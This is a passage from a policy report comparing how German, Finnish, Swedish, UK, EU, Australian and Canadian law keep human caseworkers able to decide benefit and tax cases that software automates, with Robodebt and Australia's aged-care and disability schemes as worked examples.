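Section 35a does not govern taxes or social benefits, which have their own codes and are the areas where automation saves the most work. For social benefits, section 31a of the tenth book of the Social Code (SGB X) allows full automation if there is no reason for an official to handle the individual case. The authority must also consider relevant facts that a claimant reports and the automatic procedure would not have found. If Mrs Pell wrote on her form that her employer had paid her early, a German authority could not lawfully ignore it, and the simplest way to comply would be to give the claim to a caseworker.

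Section 155(4) of Germany's Fiscal Code (*Abgabenordnung*) lets tax offices assess returns entirely by computer unless there is reason for an official to handle the case. Under section 150(7), any return that could lead to a fully automated assessment must have a section or data field where taxpayers can enter whatever they think calls for an official. An entry there counts as such a reason, so an official must handle the case.

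This is in effect an opt-out, though the statute does not call it one. The taxpayer chooses before the decision and does not have to prove that the software would get the case wrong. The tax office must then have officials who can assess the point, and it cannot cite hardship to avoid this, as a US agency could under M-24-10. The code sets no staffing level, so the number of officials depends on how many people use the field. Officials also check some randomly chosen returns.

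The German field works only if people anticipate the problem. Mrs Pell knows that her wages came early, but if she doesn't know that the program counts payments by date, she has no reason to mention the early payment. She would discover the error only from the refusal, and would then have to file an objection.

### Finland

In 2019, Finland's Deputy Parliamentary Ombudsman found that the tax administration's automated decisions lacked a sufficient legal basis. Since May 2023, chapter 8b of the Administrative Procedure Act has provided a general legal basis for such decisions.

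Under section 53e, an authority may decide a matter automatically if nothing in it requires case-by-case consideration, or if an official has already assessed the parts that do. The authority must identify in advance which features of a case need judgment. The automated decision must follow processing rules that people have written, so a model that learns its own rules from past cases cannot make the decision.

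Under section 53f, the Finnish rules also allow automated decisions only if the recipient can request a correction free of charge and a person decides that request. This condition does not apply if the authority has granted everything the applicant asked for. Related provisions in the Information Management Act require authorities to document the processing rules, check their quality and make a formal decision before they start using them.

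A Finnish agency should not have let the program refuse Mrs Pell, because moving a payment to another month requires judgment. But this safeguard depends on somebody noticing the need for judgment when the agency draws up its rules, and a Finnish agency could also overlook the provision on early wages. She would be better protected after a refusal, because her request for a correction would have to reach an official. That official would also be more likely to know the provision than an official in a fully automated office, because they would have handled other claims that the agency had kept out of the program.

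### Sweden

Sweden is much more permissive. Since July 2018, section 28 of its Administrative Procedure Act has allowed decisions to be made by one official, by several together, or automatically. The section gives state agencies a general permission to automate, and does not exclude discretionary decisions or require human review. Until parliament changed the law on local government in 2022, lawyers disagreed about whether municipalities could also automate decisions.

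People who receive an automated decision in Sweden still have the ordinary safeguards of administrative law. The agency must normally give reasons, and they can appeal to an administrative court. The agency must also correct a decision that is plainly wrong in some essential respect if new circumstances or another reason make the error clear and the correction is quick and simple. Mrs Pell might well get her money this way. But the human involved in an appeal can be a judge rather than someone at the agency, and section 28 would let the agency automate the correction too. If *SCHUFA* means that every authorising law must include a right to human intervention by the agency itself, the Swedish permission looks more open to legal challenge than the Finnish rules.

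### The United Kingdom after Article 22

The UK kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU, but has since replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D (Eduverse, *Automated individual decision-making*). Section 80 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made the change, which took effect in February 2026.

Article 22A sets the test of meaningful human involvement and requires organisations to consider how far profiling produced the decision. This makes it harder to treat a caseworker's signature under a fraud score as a human decision. Article 22B keeps a restriction only for certain decisions, chiefly those that use sensitive data. For other significant decisions, an agency no longer needs one of the three exceptions, but it still needs a legal power to make the decision.

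Article 22C requires the agency to tell people about such decisions and enable them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. These duties apply to all significant solely automated decisions, including those that a statute authorises. On paper, British claimants have a clearer right to these safeguards than claimants elsewhere in Europe, whose position under exception (b) depends on national law and on how courts read *SCHUFA*.

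People previously had a more precise right under section 14 of the Data Protection Act 2018. An agency relying on authorisation by law had to notify the person of the decision in writing. The person then had a month to ask the agency to reconsider it or to "take a new decision that is not based solely on automated processing". An agency that had lost all its caseworkers could not have taken that new decision. The 2025 act removed section 14, and its term "human intervention" gives an agency more room to offer less than a new decision.

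Article 22D lets ministers specify by regulation what does or does not count as meaningful human involvement. They could therefore change which decisions count as automated without a new act of Parliament. A loose definition would exempt more decisions from the safeguards, while a strict one would require agencies either to provide the safeguards or to have staff do more of the work.

### The Digital Omnibus

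The European Commission proposed its own rewrite of Article 22 in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to digital laws. The proposal replaces the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a rule that a significant decision may be solely automated only where one of the three exceptions applies. EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, objects that this turns a prohibition into a permission with conditions.

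A benefits agency would need an authorising law under either wording, so the change would make little immediate difference to it. The change could still matter in court, because judges tend to read exceptions to a prohibition narrowly. The Commission also wanted to let a decision count as necessary for a contract under exception (a) even if a person could have taken it, which would mainly help banks and insurers.

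The member states, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, resisted the new structure. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi welcomed an early compromise that appeared to leave Article 22 unchanged. The next compromise, in April, preserved "the structure of the prohibition with limited exemptions" and put the looser contract test in the preamble, according to the Council's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026).

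The Council of the EU's draft mandate from June, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), still provided an express right to human intervention only for decisions based on contract or consent. Negotiators could have extended the right to decisions authorised by law, where it is most needed in the public sector, but they did not do so in that draft.

The Commission also wanted the package to excuse some organisations from telling people how they use their data. Agence Europe's *Cyprus presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* reports that the Council's compromise excludes relations with public authorities from this exemption, so agencies would still have to inform claimants.

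The Commission also proposed letting organisations refuse access requests from people who abuse the right "for purposes other than the protection of their data". This could undermine *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, because a claimant who asks how the program reached its result usually wants to win an appeal. The June draft focuses on whether the organisation can show an abusive intention, which seems safer for claimants. But its preamble mentions requests meant to burden public authorities, and an understaffed agency might be tempted to see many requests that way.

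None of this is law yet. Rijo (2026) reports in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* that ambassadors agreed the Council's mandate on 21 October 2026, two weeks after considering a compromise without adopting it. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the mandate. Talks can begin only when the European Parliament has its own position, which Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects in February. Until the two institutions agree, Article 22 applies in its original form.

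### Oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates the system as well as the decision. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" AI, which includes systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. Like OMB's rules, the Act excludes software that only executes rules written by people. It would therefore cover a learned model that assessed Mrs Pell's eligibility, but not the program that refused her.

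Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk AI so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias and interpret the output. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output in a particular case and to stop the system. A related article on robustness mentions backup plans, but these are technical measures.

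Article 26 applies to the agency that uses the system. The agency must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and give them the support they need. This comes closer to requiring manual capacity than anything in M-25-21. Overseers need to know what the right decision would be before they can sensibly reverse a refusal, so a competent overseer should be able to assess at least some claims unaided. But the act does not specify how many overseers an agency needs or what share of decisions they should examine. An agency might comply by having three experienced officials oversee a system that decides ten thousand claims a week, but those officials could not take over its work.

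Article 86 of the AI Act gives people affected by a significant decision based on high-risk AI a right to an explanation from the agency. The explanation must describe the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right also covers decisions that an official makes with the help of AI, including those that fall outside Article 22 of the GDPR because a person was meaningfully involved. It applies only where EU law does not already provide such a right, and it does not entitle people to a new decision.

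Most of these rules do not apply yet. The AI Act's duties on high-risk systems used for benefits were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments have postponed them. The compromise moved the date to 2 December 2027 for uses on the act's list, such as benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes*. Parliament approved the changes on 16 June, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), and the Council gave final approval on 29 June, as EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports.

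Articles 14 and 26 therefore do not yet bind a benefits agency. Whether Article 86 does is less clear. The general application date for its chapter was 2 August 2026, but the article depends on a high-risk classification that does not take effect until December 2027. A claimant who relied on it today would probably face a dispute over whether any system yet counts as high-risk. The act as adopted in 2024 also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make older high-risk systems comply, so some may run for years without the required oversight.

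### Who has to be able to decide

The provisions differ most in whether a person enters the process automatically or only when somebody asks.

| Provision | Cases that reach a person | What the agency has to keep |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22(1), where no exception applies | All significant decisions | Officials who can decide the whole caseload |
| GDPR Article 22(3) | Those where the person asks, under a contract or consent | Staff who can intervene on request |
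| Germany, section 35a VwVfG | All decisions that involve discretion or a margin of assessment | Officials who can decide those cases |
| Germany, free-text field in tax returns | Those where the taxpayer makes an entry | Officials who can assess what taxpayers raise |
| Finland, chapter 8b | Those that need judgment, and requests for correction | Officials who can decide both |
| Sweden, section 28 | Those that reach a court on appeal | No caseworkers under this section |
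| UK, Article 22C | Those where the person asks | Staff who can intervene on request |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Those the overseers choose to examine | Competent overseers, in no set number |
| AI Act Article 86, and *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* | None | Records and a usable explanation |

The German and Finnish limits on automating discretionary decisions do the most to keep officials able to decide cases themselves, because officials practise on real cases every day and the agency cannot cut staff because few people complain. The prohibition in Article 22(1) would do even more, but a statute can override it. The German tax field and the Finnish correction procedure also require officials who can handle the substance of a case, but the agency needs only enough of them to meet demand. Article 22(3) and the British safeguards let people ask for a human but do not specify how much that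 person must be able to do.

None of the provisions requires an agency to be able to decide its automated cases by hand if it has to. Suppose a Finnish agency receives 10,000 claims a week, of which 500 need judgment and another 200 lead to requests for correction. Under the law, the agency would keep enough officials for those 700 cases. They would have the skill and legal power to decide claims and would know the current rules, but if the program stopped working, they would have 10,000 claims to decide in the first week.

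## Australia after Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government's Robodebt scheme used software to claim welfare debts from several hundred thousand people without a lawful basis. They could ask for a review, appeal to a tribunal or complain to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, but the scheme still ran for more than four years. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence, then recommended a general legal framework for automated decisions. Parliament has not passed one, but has since allowed more automation in aged care and disability support.

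### How Robodebt created debts

Benefits for Australian jobseekers and students depend on what they earn each fortnight. Recipients reported their earnings every fortnight to Centrelink, the office that pays benefits, while employers reported each worker's annual pay to the tax office. Officials at the Department of Human Services, which ran Centrelink, had long compared the two records. If the records did not match, an official investigated and could ask the employer for payslips before deciding whether the person owed anything.

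From 2015 the department moved this work to software in stages. The system sent recipients a request to confirm or correct the annual figure online. If they did not answer, or could not document their pay for each fortnight, the system divided the annual figure evenly across the period of employment and recalculated their benefit. Anything they had received above the new amount became a debt.

Suppose Mr Doyle, a fruit picker, has no work for the first half of a year. He reports no earnings and correctly receives $500 in benefits in each of 13 fortnights. He then earns $2,000 a fortnight for the other 13 and claims no benefits. His tax record shows $26,000 and gives the whole year as his period of employment, so the system counts $1,000 in every fortnight. If recipients can earn $150 a fortnight without losing any benefit and lose 50 cents for each dollar above that, earnings of $1,000 reduce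 the benefit by $425. The system therefore calculates that Mr Doyle was overpaid $425 in each of the 13 fortnights he received benefits, and bills him for $5,525 he does not owe.

Averaging is accurate only for people who earn the same amount every fortnight. People who move on and off benefits often have casual or seasonal work, so the department applied the method to the people it suited least. The program that refused Mrs Pell made a similar mistake when it assigned her wages to a month when she had not earned them.

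The change also moved the burden of proof from officials, who had previously gathered the evidence for a debt, to Mr Doyle. He now had to disprove the debt, perhaps with payslips from an orchard he had left years before. If he had lost them or never saw the letter, the averaged income figure still applied.

Officials had looked into about 20,000 mismatches a year. By late 2016 the system was sending about 20,000 letters a week. Checking them all by hand would have required roughly fifty times as many officials, so the department could not simply have gone back to the old method at the new scale.

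In 2021 the Federal Court approved a class action settlement and put the unlawful debts at about $1.76 billion, claimed from some 433,000 people. The government had collected about $751 million from 381,000 of them. It repaid that money and cancelled the outstanding debts. Edward Santow and Sarah Sacher, writing for the University of Technology Sydney (UTS 2026), put the number of people affected at half a million and the eventual cost to taxpayers at about $2 billion. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further $475 million in compensation.

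### Why appeals did not stop the scheme

The Royal Commission, led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023. It found that removing people from the process was a key factor in the harm. An official with Mr Doyle's file could have seen that his benefits stopped when his wages began, or telephoned the orchard. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Use of automated decision-making by government* (2024), the Commission regarded human intervention as one of the most effective safeguards against the failure of an automated system.

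People reached a human through appeals, and some won. From early 2017, members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal set debts aside because an average could not prove what someone had earned in a particular fortnight. But the tribunal did not publish social security decisions at this first level. The department accepted the individual rulings and did not appeal to the next level, where a published decision would have put the whole scheme in doubt. It kept averaging everyone else's income until November 2019, when it conceded a test case in the Federal Court.

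Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, had already advised in 2014 that averaging would need a change in the law. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated the scheme in 2017 but did not resolve whether it was lawful. The Royal Commission later found that officials had misled the Ombudsman's office.

The Attorney-General's Department acknowledges that considerable harm can occur before appeals stop unlawful action. Under Robodebt, the tribunal had the authority to cancel a debt and members who could decide a case properly. But each ruling was binding in only one case, and nobody had to check other cases for the same error. An appeals system can therefore work well for the people who use it while the software repeats the error in cases nobody appeals.

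### The Royal Commission's recommendations

Two of the Commission's recommendations concern automation in general. In Recommendation 17.1, the Commission said the government should consider a consistent legal framework for automation in its services. It also said that where an agency automates decisions, people should have a clear path to review, the agency's website should explain the process in plain language, and independent experts should be able to examine the business rules and algorithms. In Recommendation 17.2, it said the government should consider giving a new or existing body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions, covering their technical aspects, fairness, bias and ease of use.

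Neither recommendation mentions staff who could do the work without the software, and a person who asks for a review may reach only someone who reruns the software.

The Attorney-General's Department consulted on a framework from November 2024 to January 2025. It counted 46 instances of federal legislation that authorised automated decisions, the oldest dating from 2001. Only some included safeguards. The department also listed the loss of skills among human decision-makers as a risk of automation, citing a 2004 warning from an advisory council.

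Three of the options in its paper would give officials something to decide:

- The system could refer a case to an official when the information does not fit the programmed rules.
- The system could make only favourable decisions, with officials considering every potentially adverse one.
- Officials could have the power to substitute their own decision for the computer's.

Any of them might have helped Mrs Pell, although her case would have been referred only if the program had detected that her early wages did not fit. The department doubted that officials should consider every adverse decision. It argued that where the law leaves no discretion, a referral would add cost and delay without changing the result. That is true if the software applies the correct law to the correct facts. Robodebt involved no discretion either, in the sense that a person's earnings in a fortnight are a matter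 of fact, but an official's check would have changed a great many results.

The department published a summary of the consultation in August 2025, and the government renewed its commitment to a framework in July 2026. The government has not yet introduced a bill.

### Aged care assessors without an override

In aged care, the government kept the assessors but took away their power to change the result. An assessor meets an older person who wants help at home and answers the questions in the Integrated Assessment Tool. One algorithm then places the person in one of eight funding levels, and another sets their priority. HelloCare (2025) reports that guidance from May 2025 explicitly let assessors adjust the tool's results. They lost this power on 1 November 2025, when a new Aged Care Act took effect. According to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*, a Senate inquiry heard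 that the government decided to remove it in the lead-up to its 2024–25 budget.

The minister for aged care, Sam Rae, has denied that AI determines anyone's support, and the department describes the tool as a set of rules. OMB's requirements and the EU's AI Act would therefore not cover it. Article 22 of the GDPR probably would, because the assessors answer the tool's questions but have no say in how it uses the answers.

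Brown reports in *Labor backs down on irreversible age care algorithm* that more than a thousand people had asked for a review by the time the government agreed to let humans overrule the tool. Requests had risen nearly sixfold, according to Liao's *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*. Ageing Australia, which represents care providers, said it had more than 150 examples of incorrect results. A thousand requests is not many for a system that handled more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25, but older people may have seen little point in asking when their own assessor could not change the result.

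The Greens, the conservative Coalition and the independent senator David Pocock co-sponsored a bill to restore the override, and the Senate passed it. The bill would let qualified assessors overturn a result if they believed the tool had underestimated someone's needs or priority, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*. Labor, which governs and has a majority in the lower house, voted against it. Rae promised instead that the government would design its own mechanism (Egan, 2026, *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*).

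On 26 October 2026 the Commonwealth Ombudsman found that the department had administered the system unreasonably (EconoTimes, *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions*, 2026). Under current law, assessors cannot replace the tool's decision, even when they consider it clinically inappropriate. The Ombudsman also found that the department had followed neither of the Royal Commission's recommendations on automation, and said that without more transparency the tool was a "technological black box".

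The Ombudsman did not test whether the tool's results were clinically correct or how often they were wrong. The department defended the tool by pointing to 22,000 live trials and to the assessments of 2024–25, which it had used to revise the algorithm. The Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. The government can also reasonably argue for standard results, since funding is limited and two assessors might treat the same person differently. But it could let assessors depart from the tool and monitor how often each one does.

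The Ombudsman recommended a law that would let officials replace a decision if it is clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests. The department only "noted" this and pointed to a narrower escalation process for complex cases. The government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to start in January 2027 and an independent review of the algorithms to report in the first half of that year. *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (Yesil, 2026) reports that a Senate committee asked in November for immediate legislation to allow an override.

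Aged care assessors have most of what manual capacity requires. They meet the older person, collect the evidence and have recent experience of adjusting results. They no longer have the legal authority to do so, but parliament could restore it quickly while they still have that experience. Manual capacity would be harder to restore in ten years, when many assessors would never have had to judge the right level of funding themselves.

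An agency can also have legal discretion but no procedure for using it. In 2022 parliament gave officials more discretion over whether to cut off payments to jobseekers who had not met their obligations, such as applying for work. But for more than two years, the largely automated system incorrectly stopped people's payments before officials could use that discretion, according to iTnews' *Job seekers had payments cancelled unlawfully by gov IT system*.

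### The disability insurance law of 2026

The National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) funds support for Australians with a permanent and significant disability. In May 2026 the government introduced a bill to slow the growth in the scheme's cost. InDaily Queensland's *Sweeping NDIS changes get the green light* (2026) reports that the Senate passed the bill in August by 28 votes to 12, after a deal between the major parties. It became law on 20 August, and its automation provisions took effect a week later.

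The bill was mainly intended to slow spending growth, which the government expects it to reduce by $37.8 billion over four years, according to the Parliamentary Library's *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026). The government said the aim of automation was "high quality, efficient and timely services". The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026) says the automation provisions would let computers be used for "some administrative tasks, such as processing claims and payments".

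The provisions go much further than that description. Section 59B lets the chief executive of the agency that runs the NDIS arrange for a computer program to act under the law, even where the action requires discretion, an evaluative judgment or a state of mind, such as being satisfied that something is true. Section 59C applies this to paying or rejecting claims and to approving plans under the older rules. The minister can add other provisions by legislative instrument, and the government has mentioned age and residency checks and planning under the new rules as possible additions.

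In *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, a submission on the bill as introduced, Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026) wrote that they knew of no earlier Australian law that expressly automated discretion. By contrast, section 35a of German law excludes discretionary decisions from full automation. The government replied that the minister would add provisions only after work to ensure that they suited automation, and that a human could oversee the final decision when a program made a recommendation. Brennan and colleagues found nothing in the bill that required staff to provide this oversight. The chief executive must write a standard operating procedure for automating evaluative actions, but parliament cannot veto it.

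Only the chief executive can replace a computer's decision under the new substitution power. Section 202(2A) of the bill prohibited delegating this power to staff, so caseworkers who noticed an obvious mistake could not use it to correct the mistake themselves. Brennan and colleagues say it was the only power the chief executive could not delegate. The scheme had 774,456 participants in March 2026. If one in a hundred asked the chief executive to replace a decision each year, there would be about 30 requests every working day, and the bill did not oblige the chief executive to consider them.

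The government amended the bill in July and August. The July amendments added a duty to publish details of certain automated arrangements at least seven days before they start, and an independent review in 2029 that must examine participants' rights to review and appeal. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026) lists the August amendments, none of which concerns automation or the substitution power. But *NDIS Bill 2026 passes into law*, by Plan Partners, a company that manages participants' funding, lists human review of automated decisions among the changes. This may refer to an amendment from another party or to review rights that already existed.

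The August amendments reflect some lessons from Robodebt. Before them, the bill would have made participants repay any payment for which they had not kept the required records, putting the burden of proof on the recipient, as Robodebt had. The amendments require the agency to tell people that a debt exists and why, give them 28 days to respond, and explain any decision to recover the money. People without the right records can offer other evidence. But an automated system could send the notice and the explanation, and the department's summary mentions no requirement that an official consider the response.

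Another amendment applies when participants ask the agency to reassess their plan because their circumstances have changed. If the agency has not decided within 90 days, the law treats the request as refused. Participants can then seek a review instead of waiting indefinitely, but an agency with too few caseworkers can also refuse a request without anyone having looked at it.

### Appeals that lead back to the software

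From April 2027, assessors will start interviewing NDIS participants using a standard questionnaire called I-CAN, and the answers will determine each participant's budget. Under the model the government announced in 2025, staff can no longer amend the resulting plan and can only request a new assessment with different inputs. The agency said I-CAN was not an automated system because trained assessors would conduct the interviews. Brennan and colleagues reply that involving a human makes a process less automated only if that person has real power over the outcome.

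They also warn that appeals will have the same limitation. The Administrative Review Tribunal, which replaced the tribunal of the Robodebt years, would no longer be able to change a plan directly and could only order the agency to carry out another assessment. An assessor would then enter new answers and the software would calculate a new budget, so the appeal could end without a person deciding how much support the participant needs.

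Participants could challenge the approval of a plan but not the assessment on its own. Brennan and colleagues trace this limit to the proposed rules for the new plans and to a January 2026 government fact sheet, which treats the assessment as "an input into the decision to approve a plan". They also cite the Law Council of Australia and a press report that the agency had received legal advice to the same effect. The bill's automation provisions do not impose this limit. Section 59B(11) stated that the chief executive's power to substitute a decision did not restrict other rights of review.

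There is therefore good evidence of what the government intended, but weaker evidence of what the law requires. The tribunal might interpret its powers more broadly, and it has not been able to rule on the new plans because they have not started.

Internal review is also uncertain. Santow and Sacher wrote for UTS that, for automated decisions, the bill removed the usual review by a more senior officer. They were more cautious in their longer submission, where they noted that the existing act does not let the chief executive review their own decisions. They asked the government to clarify how internal review would work when only the chief executive may replace a computer's decision.

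If the government's description is right, an appeal would still help participants whose assessor had recorded something wrongly. For example, if a woman can dress herself only on good days and the assessor entered that she needs no help, a new interview could correct the error. A new interview would not help if the assessor had recorded everything accurately but the software gave too little weight to an unusual combination of disabilities, because the same answers would produce the same budget. In this respect the tribunal would be weaker than its predecessor, which could cancel Mr Doyle's debt.

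### Kate Chaney's bill

On 7 September 2026 Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced the Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill. It would implement both of the Royal Commission's recommendations across federal departments and agencies, according to The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt*. Chaney summarises the bill in *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) as requiring human oversight and override for high-risk decisions, a fast right to review, and transparency about where agencies use automation.

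Agencies would also have to tell people when automation determined an outcome, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman would oversee a public register of automated systems. Kate Chaney MP's *Push for path to appeal computer-determined health care* (2026) reports that at least 23 agencies were using automated decision-making, but only four explicitly disclosed this on their websites.

Chaney consulted more than 760 of her constituents. Over 80 per cent of those she surveyed were uncomfortable with automated government decisions about them, and nearly 80 per cent wanted mandatory rules. The respondents all live in one electorate and may have answered because the subject worried them, so the figures are a poor guide to national opinion.

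The government is unlikely to support the bill because it is developing its own safeguards. A spokesperson for the attorney-general, Michelle Rowland, said consultations were continuing to ensure the framework was "appropriate, effective, and durable". Chaney criticised the government's promised aged care mechanism because it covers only "clearly incorrect" cases and does not apply outside aged care, so the same problem could arise at another agency.

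The override in Chaney's bill would probably do more for manual capacity than its other provisions because, like oversight under the EU's AI Act, it requires people who can assess a case themselves. But her summary of the bill doesn't set a minimum number of these people or require them to practise. An override also requires a result from the software, so it doesn't help when the software produces nothing.

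The Attorney-General's Department's consultation included the option of automating only favourable decisions, which would keep more officials practised at deciding claims. An agency that refused 2,000 of its 10,000 weekly claims would need people to decide those 2,000. This works for benefits that a claimant either gets or doesn't. It is harder to apply to a care budget, because the same amount may be generous for one person and a serious cut for another.

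Brennan and colleagues would generally keep discretion and evaluative judgment with people and let ordinary officers replace a computer's decision. They also want the NDIS agency to train its staff to review automated decisions, with training that covers the underlying law. Their proposal comes closest of the Australian ones to preserving trained staff with legal authority, but like the others, it lets the agency decide how many staff to have and how much time to allow for each case.

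None of these proposals requires an agency to show that it could manage without its software. The auditor in recommendation 17.2 could check this, but the Royal Commission did not include it in the auditor's suggested tasks. If the aged care tool failed, assessors could still visit people, and many could still judge what help those people need, but assessors would apparently have no legal power to award it.

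## Contingency plans for when a decision system fails

Agencies usually set out in a contingency plan what they will do when their software fails. Canada, the United States and the EU all have rules or standards for such plans, which mostly concern getting the software running again. They could in principle also require an agency to keep enough people to decide its automated cases by hand, which the rules on opt-outs, review and appeals do not require.

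### Three kinds of failure

The simplest failure is a short outage. Suppose a rent-supplement program's decision system goes down on Monday morning and comes back on Wednesday. The agency can hold a tenant's claim for two days, and the tenant loses nothing if the rent is due the following week. IT staff do most of the work. Caseworkers only have to find the few claims that can't wait, such as one from a tenant who faces eviction on Tuesday, and decide those by hand.

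An agency may have to stop using a decision program for months because a court rules it unlawful, the agency discovers a serious error in it, or the supplier goes out of business. Backup copies don't help after a court order or an error, because a restored program would make the same bad decisions. The agency needs people to decide claims until it has a lawful replacement, and its backlog grows while they decide fewer claims than arrive.

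A program can also keep running but make wrong decisions, as Robodebt did for more than four years. No one reports a technical fault, because the system is working as designed. Someone has to notice the error from complaints, appeals or spot checks, and someone needs the authority to stop the program. The agency then has to reopen past decisions as well as decide new claims. If the program has been refusing people like Mrs Pell for a year, caseworkers have to reassess all the refusals from that year.

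### Canada's four impact levels

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making took effect in April 2019. Federal departments must assess each system with a questionnaire before using it, and the result determines which of the directive's duties apply. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a guide last updated in May 2026, explains the scoring. The 65 risk questions are worth up to 169 points, and a system's level depends on the percentage it scores. The table combines the current score ranges with duties from the April 2023 text of the directive.

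| Level | Likely impact of a decision | Score | Who may decide | Staff training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none, reversible and brief | 0–25% | Software alone | None |
| II | Moderate, probably reversible and short-term | 26–50% | Software alone | Documentation on the system |
| III | High, hard to reverse and ongoing | 51–75% | A human must make the final decision | Documentation and courses |
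| IV | Very high, irreversible and perpetual | 76–100% | A human must make the final decision | Documentation and recurring courses, with a check that staff complete them |

The 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's directive required no continuity plan at Level I. At higher levels, departments had to establish "system recovery strategies, business continuity plans, and other relevant security controls" in case the system was unavailable. A continuity plan could have caseworkers take over the claims, but a department could plausibly also comply by planning to restore the program from a backup copy. The directive did not specify staff numbers, case volumes or a date for an exercise. The training in the table covers how the system works, so an official could complete every course without learning to decide a claim unaided.

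Exempting Level I makes sense if the concern is the harm from a single wrong decision, but it makes less sense for outages, because the damage from an outage also depends on how many cases the agency can no longer decide. A program that makes many minor decisions can be Level I, and the department may then have neither a contingency plan nor anyone who still does the work. For example, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a Level I machine-learning tool in employment insurance lists the continuity requirement as "None". Staff spot-check the tool's results by hand, which can reveal errors but doesn't mean that the department has enough people to replace the tool.

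At Levels III and IV, a human has to make the final decision, so the department always has officials with the legal power to decide. If the system is withdrawn for a long time, having these officials may matter more than the continuity plan. But officials who are used to receiving a finished assessment may need far longer to decide a case from the original documents.

A department can also lower a system's level. It may deduct 15 per cent from the system's risk score if it earns at least 80 per cent of the 77 points available for measures that reduce risk. A system that scores 90 of the 169 risk points, or 53 per cent, would be Level III. If the department earns 62 points for these measures, the score falls to 76.5, or 45 per cent, and the system is Level II. Under the 2023 text, the software may then decide alone. The points for these measures come from consultations, data quality, procedural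 fairness and privacy, so a department could reach Level II without showing that anyone can do the work by hand.

### Changes to the Canadian duty since 2019

Canada's requirement to plan for system failure has moved towards IT security over time. *Government of Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a summary by the law firm Osler, describes the earlier requirement as "contingency plans and backup systems", depending on the impact level. During the third review of the directive, Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat (2023) proposed aligning this requirement with the terms of its security policy, which led to the wording about recovery strategies and security controls.

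The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat proposed removing the contingency planning duty altogether in its next review, the *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), on the grounds that the Policy on Government Security and its supporting rules already cover continuity. The proposal has some merit, because a department has to plan for its services as a whole and separate plans for each program might conflict. But the directive linked continuity to the impact of decisions on people, and officials who plan under a security policy may think about restoring computer systems before they think about the caseworkers needed in the meantime.

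The revised directive, which has applied since June 2025, may have kept the continuity duty that the 2024 draft deleted. The Secretariat's 2026 guide cites some of the directive's section numbers, and these leave room for one more clause than the draft had in the part that used to contain the duty. This is weak evidence that the duty survived, and it doesn't show what the clause now requires.

Other proposals in the same review would help more when a system makes wrong decisions. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) would require departments to record complaints, unexpected impacts and every human override, and to use these records to correct problems. Even at Levels I and II, people would take part in quality assurance and could override decisions, which would give at least a few officials some practice at judging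 cases.

The 2023 text also gave departments partial protection against losing a supplier. Departments had to obtain and keep every released version of proprietary software, and the government retained the right to access and test it for purposes such as audits and court cases. If the supplier of Mrs Pell's program closed, a department would still have a copy. But the clause did not mention a right to keep using the software, and someone would have to update it when the income limit next changed.

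The impact questionnaire contains the most direct question about manual capacity. Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025), a draft from that spring, asks whether a non-automated alternative is "planned and available" if the system is unavailable for an extended period. Departments answer yes or no. Unlike many of the other questions, this one does not ask them to describe their arrangements, so a department could answer "yes" whether it has hundreds of trained caseworkers or only a short written plan.

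Some of the other answers could help a reader judge that "yes". Departments have to state whether the project will have major effects on the number or roles of their staff, and what would happen if they did not deploy the system. One possible answer to the second question is "Service cannot be delivered at all". Departments can also say they are automating because humans could not do the task in a reasonable time. A department that gives this reason and also claims to have a non-automated alternative ought to explain how the alternative would work.

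Answering "no" is unlikely to change a system's level. In the current scoring, all the questions about the system together account for 17 of the 169 risk points, and each level covers about 42, so lacking an alternative could raise the level only of a system already near the boundary.

### US federal IT standards

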